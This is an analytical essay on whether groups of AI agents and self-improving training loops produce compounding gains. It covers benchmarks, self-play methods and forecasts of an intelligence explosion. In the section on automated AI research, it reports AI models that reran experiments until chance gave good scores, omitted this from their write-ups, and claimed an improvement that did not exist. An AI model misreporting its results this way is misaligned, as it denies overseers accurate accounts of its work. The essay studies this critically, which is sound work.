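Teams did not beat independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, one agent solved 52.5%, and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The official check runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks available earlier can mislead them. In a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the public test covered subscribing, while the official one also covered sending announcements and unsubscribing. Two independent agents also had two chances to succeed, while a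 team submitted only one result. The experiment was small, but the result fits the model. If agents can't tell which partial progress is real, the task effectively has a single stage, so sharing progress doesn't speed it up.

### More speed or more ability

Naam thinks that parallel agents mostly add speed. He interprets the experiments so far as showing that their gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". He compares the experimental curves with those in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, using one chart that goes up to 100 agents and another that extrapolates to a billion. The experimental curves lie far below the forecasts on both charts, and by several orders of magnitude at a billion agents.

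Part of that gap depends on the shape of the curve. The second chart uses each curve's gain from one to ten agents as its unit. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, a curve reaches 2 units at 100 agents and 9 at a billion. If ability instead grows with the square root of the number of agents, it reaches about 4 units at 100 and 14,600 at a billion. The difference between the curves is moderate at sizes researchers can test but enormous at sizes too large to test. The chart also doesn't show how large the first gain was, so a task on which ten agents helped a great deal can look the same as one on which they barely helped.

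Still, much of the evidence supports Naam. Thirty copies of one model were worth at most 1.53 independent voters, and in the maze experiment, communication stopped helping once eight or more agents were searching. Park and colleagues suggest that gains from communication compound with team size, because a team of three matched 4.3 times as many independent agents and a team of five matched 6.6 times as many. But the solve rate rose by about 2.1 percentage points per added agent from one agent to three, and by only 1.7 from three to five. The ratio grew because additional independent attempts add so little. A better base model has helped far more than a bigger team, since GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark where five Sonnet agents scored 8%.

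Developers had not trained most of these groups to work together, which is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation. Training can make a large difference. It raised the success rate of the number-sorting teams from 1.6% to 93%, though those were teams of four small models on a task that no member could do alone. The best-known commercial example supports Naam's view. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* gives a 4.5-fold cut in waiting time as the headline gain from training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to direct agents in parallel. So the lack of training isn't yet evidence that large groups would solve much harder problems.

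The stronger reply is that the returns from adding agents depend on the task, so no single curve describes them all. Naam partly accepts this. He writes that progress may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems, and that there is less experimental data than he would like. When the task is to find many separate things, such as security flaws, more agents can keep adding results until few are left to find. When the task has stages that a checker can confirm, agents can build on one another's breakthroughs. When it has one answer and the agents share a misconception about it, a thousand more copies may not help.

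Speed alone can also matter a great deal. In 88 hours, ten thousand agents can do at most 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take 100 agents about a year. Even if the Navier–Stokes group gained only speed, it may have cut a year's search to four days. Nobody has tried the search with 100 agents, so it's also possible that they would never have found the proof.

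## Whether the gains compound

A group can gain something from every round of learning and still come to a halt. How far it gets depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Let aₜ be the group's ability after t rounds and gₜ the gain from the next round, where every round costs the same number of tokens:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = r·gₜ

The gains compound if r is at least 1. With a first gain of 10, the total gain is:

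| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 200 | 1,867 |

When each gain is half the previous one, as in the airline example at the outset, the total never passes 20. When gains are constant (r = 1), the total rises in a straight line, and when they grow, it soon exceeds the totals in the other two cases. But after two rounds the totals for r = 1 and r = 1.2 differ by only 2, so it is hard to distinguish steady from accelerating progress in an experiment that stops at two or three generations.

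Real gains rarely keep a fixed ratio. If each round's gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains keep shrinking, but their total has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly and reaches only 52 after 100 rounds. Even growing gains can add up slowly. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Each gain is larger than the last, so premise 6 holds, but after time T the machine's intelligence is only about T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

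### Why a test with a ceiling can't settle it

Most tests have a maximum score of 100%, so a group that starts at 61% can gain at most 39 points. If its first round adds 30 points, the second can add at most nine, even if the group is learning faster. Gains that double from 2 points to 4 to 8 will also reach the maximum within a few rounds. Shrinking gains on such a test therefore don't disprove compounding, and even when gains grow at first, the test can't show whether they would keep growing.

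One remedy is a measure without a ceiling, such as the speed of a program. Another is to convert accuracy p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal steps of 1. The conversion accounts for the last few points usually being harder to get, but equal steps don't necessarily take equal amounts of learning.

### Four generations of planning

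He and colleagues ran their training method for several generations on PlanBench problems that require rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Each of four 9-billion-parameter agents writes a draft plan, checks it, revises it after reading the other drafts, and reviews the others' final plans anonymously. The group submits the plan with the best reviews. A simulator then tests the plans, and the next generation trains on those that work. A new generation replaces the old one only if it does clearly better on 800 fresh problems.

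| Generation | Group accuracy | Step in log-odds | Gain on fresh problems | One agent's first draft | Calls cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.3% | | | 37.1% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 1.33 | 29.5 points | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 0.91 | 8.0 points | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 0.05 | 2.4 points | 63.0% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.19 | 2.1 points | 67.2% | 26.5% |

The group's gains shrank sharply. The 100% limit on accuracy explains only part of this, because the gains also shrank in log-odds. The later gains are noisy, and between the second and third generations the group solved only one more of the 300 problems used to measure accuracy. The first drafts are better evidence because they were far below 100%. Their successive gains in log-odds were 0.45, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.19, so single agents' planning also improved more slowly after the second generation.

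The last column suggests that much of the progress may have come from agents learning to finish within the limit of 8,192 tokens per call, which He and colleagues also consider possible. A group can learn this only once, so the gain would not compound. At the start, most calls ran into the limit. The share of calls that finished rose from 40% to 74%, and the success rate of first drafts rose almost in step, staying at 87% to 92% of that share throughout. The match is only rough because the share of finished calls covers all four kinds of call, not just first drafts.

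The first generation also improved by choosing better among its agents' plans, a gain that later generations could not repeat. The base group submitted a working plan for 61.3% of problems, although at least one of its four agents had found one for 68.3%. After one round of training, these figures were 85.7% and 86.0%, which left almost no room for better choices. He and colleagues ran no single-agent training for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement required a group.

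### Ten rounds of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, but the score falls to zero if it makes enough mistakes to lose all its lives. For each deal, the agents played four games, and the best one became training data if it beat the average. This test leaves plenty of room at the top:

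| Generation | Rounds of training it took | Score | Gain over its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.11 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.52 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.48 | 0.13 |

The gains don't clearly compound. The second was three and a half times the first, but it came after four failed rounds in a row, so it averaged only 0.47 per round, less than the first. The scoring rule also exaggerates the jump. The base agents played 1.36 cards per game but lost every game, while the first generation played only 1.21 and survived 44% of the time. It had learned to score by playing less, because the filter on the training data had removed every uncertain play. The second generation never lost all its lives, so further gains could come only from playing more cards correctly.

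The gains then faded while the score was still below a fifth of the maximum. The last two gains, of 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, may not be real. He and colleagues required a gain of just over one standard error to release a new generation, and a candidate with no real improvement would reach that by chance about one time in six.

Still, learning from its own latest games helped the group. In a control run, agents trained on the games of one fixed generation and levelled off near 2.9. The group that kept renewing its training data reached about 4.5, so its better play had produced better training data for the next generation. Gains can contribute to later gains in this way even as they get smaller. They were closest to constant on HiddenBench, at 4 to 7 points per generation after the first, but three of the eight rounds there produced no improvement that passed the test.

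### Running out of problems

He and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a shortage of problems that the group solves only some of the time, which are the ones it learns most from. In reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always produces a mixture of successes and failures, which the algorithm can learn from. At a success rate of 95%, all eight attempts succeed two thirds of the time. At 99%, they all succeed 92% of the time, so the model learns nothing from most of the computation.

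This explanation fits PlanBench, where most problems involved only five blocks and the group soon solved nearly all of them. It fits Hanabi less well, because the group still had room to gain another 20 points on every deal. Its games may instead have stopped varying in useful ways. If a group's four games on a deal are all about equally weak, picking the best one gives the next generation little to imitate.

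A group that doesn't have enough suitable problems could write its own. He and colleagues recommend giving self-improving groups a source of new problems, and other researchers have tried having the agents write them.

### From board games to self-made problems

The model for this idea is AlphaZero, the self-taught game program mentioned earlier, which David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018. It learned chess, shogi and Go by repeating these steps:

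1. A neural network looks at a position, rates the possible moves and predicts who will win.
2. A search tries out 800 continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at better ratings of the moves.
3. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
4. The network trains to predict the search's ratings and the winner.

Each AlphaZero search finds better moves than its network would alone, and the next search starts from a better network. Its opponent is always equally strong, so the games never become too easy. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, but its chess rating flattened out well before the nine hours ended.

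A language model has no opponent of this kind when it proves a theorem or writes a booking system. Another copy of the model must invent a solvable problem of the right difficulty with a checkable answer.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) gets its answers by running code. One model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, work out an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the model earns

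1 − s

for writing it, but nothing if s is 0 or 1. It therefore does best with tasks that it can solve only occasionally. Without any human-written problems, this training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 10.2 points across mathematics and programming tests. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2 points and one with 3 billion gained 5.7. The smallest model levelled off early, while the larger two were still improving after 200 steps.

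*R-Zero* (2025) tries to do without the computer's check. It starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers each one several times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

which is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on the problems of middling difficulty, treating the most common answer as correct. The results by round on a set of mathematics tests were:

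| Round | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

More than three quarters of the total gain came in the first round. When the researchers checked the Solver's training answers against a stronger model, 79% were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. This decline is hard to avoid because the Challenger is rewarded when the Solver's answers disagree, which happens when a problem is hard but also when it is badly worded or has no answer. A vote among copies also becomes a less reliable way to mark problems as they get harder. If accuracy kept falling by eight points a round, most of the training answers would be wrong by the fifth round. The analysis of filtered training by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues suggests that the model would then learn more wrong answers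 than right ones.

The code checker keeps the answers correct but limits the group to tasks that a program can express. Voting can be used on any question, but it becomes less reliable as the questions get harder.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) rewards a teacher copy of the model for the progress its problems produce in a student copy. The student practises on the teacher's problems, then attempts a small set of real problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts at each. The teacher earns a reward if the student improves on these. This method avoided the instability and loss of variety common in systems that reward difficulty, and the student made progress where ordinary reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. Whether the teacher's questions were well posed mattered more than whether its answers were correct. The system still depended on outside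 input, however, because people had supplied the hard problems used to reward the teacher. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a different outside source. Its agents write and answer questions with the help of a search engine, which gives them access to facts that neither copy has learned.

The airline's tester could similarly write practice bookings for the programmer, with routes across the date line in both directions, and an independent calendar program could supply the right dates. If another copy of the model supplied them, practice could reinforce the shared misunderstanding.

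### Getting better at improving

Everything so far measures how well agents do a task. Premise 6 also depends on whether they become better at producing improvements, and on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If sₜ is the group's skill at improving itself and dₜ the difficulty of the next improvement, then gₜ = sₜ/dₜ and

r = (growth of s per round) / (growth of d per round)

Suppose that in each round the agents become 20% better at improving, but the next improvement becomes 50% harder. Each gain is then r = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 times the previous one. The gains shrink even though the agents are getting better at improving, and the total can never exceed five times the first gain.

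Researchers can separate the two quantities by asking the original agent and an improved one to each improve the same program on the same budget, then comparing the results. Using the same program keeps the difficulty fixed.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program that asks a language model for several improvements to a piece of code and keeps the best. They then ran the program on itself, judging each new version by how well it improved other code. Later versions were better than the original at improving code when the model was GPT-4, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-modifying agents described earlier, gains tapered off sooner when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, was built on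 the finding that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

Other reported progress does not settle whether the gains compound. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the field, describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and retained seven successive self-improvements. It also did better on unfamiliar tasks and cheated less, but there was no evidence that the final version was any better at making the next improvement. The same article warns against misreading OpenAI's "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, but does not directly measure whether its contributions grow from one model to the next. The September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out more generally that repeated optimisation alone is not recursive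 improvement.

### Can agents invent a better way to train?

An agent that invented better training methods could improve every later model. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this for the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method or had internet access.

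On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods in the code available to the model. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. If a method has no effect and scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will beat the true average by about 1.2 points on average. Both models acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate their results, but their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. A self-improving group that accepted such reports could record progress in every round without improving. It would need fresh tests to detect this, like the unseen problems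 that He and colleagues used before each release.

Newer models that appeared to know the human method from their training data still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So the models were limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports two case studies, argues that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that success in much of AI research is hard to verify.

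Owen and Bye tested only one invention. They also used single agents, and a well-organised group might have done better. They note that recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against full automation in late 2026, but weak evidence about when it might happen.

### When agents help to build the next model

AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

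Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid self-improvement, estimate that this acceleration is five months ahead of that scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

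Most of the argument depends on that condition. A speed-up that stays at 1.7 would fit 2.4 years of progress at the old pace into 17 months. But if every "year" of progress multiplied the speed by 1.7 again, the first would take seven months, the next four, and the one after that two and a half. All later years of progress, however many, would fit within the same 17 months. A single measurement of today's speed can't distinguish between these two cases.

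Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback is much too weak for the second. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is the further progress that each unit of progress produces, his estimate corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2 units. A gain of 10 points would bring another one or two, then a fraction of a point, and feedback would add only 11% to 25% in total to what people, chips and data achieve. He argues that the loop is weak because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In the terms used above, d grows faster than s. *Lossy self-improvement* likewise expects a trend closer to a straight line than an exponential.

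Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. If METR's later estimate is right, it seriously challenges that claim, but it doesn't overturn his main argument, because research can move to a higher speed and stay there. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are thin. The most useful evidence would be repeated measurements of the same company, showing whether the speed-up grows with each new model after allowing for the company's additional chips and staff.

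Chips could hold back the loop even if the agents' research kept improving. *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, a set of course notes, models this with two equations:

dI/dt ∝ I^α · C^(1−α)

dC/dt ∝ I^c

I is intelligence, C is computing power, and α is the relative importance of intelligence in research. If c is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. If c equals 1, it grows exponentially. If c is below 1, the process "fizzles", in the notes' wording, although intelligence keeps growing by a smaller and smaller fraction of its current level in each period. For example, with both α and c at one half, intelligence grows with the sixth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 64.

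In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each cycle of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. If designing, training and testing a new model always took at least a month, ability would be finite at every date, no matter how quickly the gains grew, though Ord points out that growth could still be faster than exponential. The 17-month calculation therefore describes a mathematical limit, and the pattern would break before reaching it because real training runs take time.

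### What a new base model changes

Most of this argument is no longer about the original claim. A group of fixed copies, or of copies fine-tuned from one model, starts with that model's knowledge and tendencies, and much of any further training may only sharpen them. If the agents design a successor and train it from scratch, with more data and a better architecture, the old model's limits no longer apply, and the sharpening results don't limit what the successor can do.

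But the successor's ability would no longer show what the group had learned from working together, because a model trained with ten times the computation might be better even if the agents' ideas contributed nothing. To measure their contribution, an evaluator would need to train two models with the same data and computation, one using the agents' methods and one using the best methods available without them. To measure what interaction contributed, the evaluator would need to compare methods from a communicating group with methods from isolated agents given the same research budget. METR's estimate covers a whole company, including its people and its growing supply of chips, so it can't separate these effects.

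The baseline would also have to change to the successor model. If the airline replaced its four agents with copies of the successor, they might handle date-line bookings perfectly on their first morning. The test would still be whether four agents working and learning together could do more than the same model could in independent attempts.
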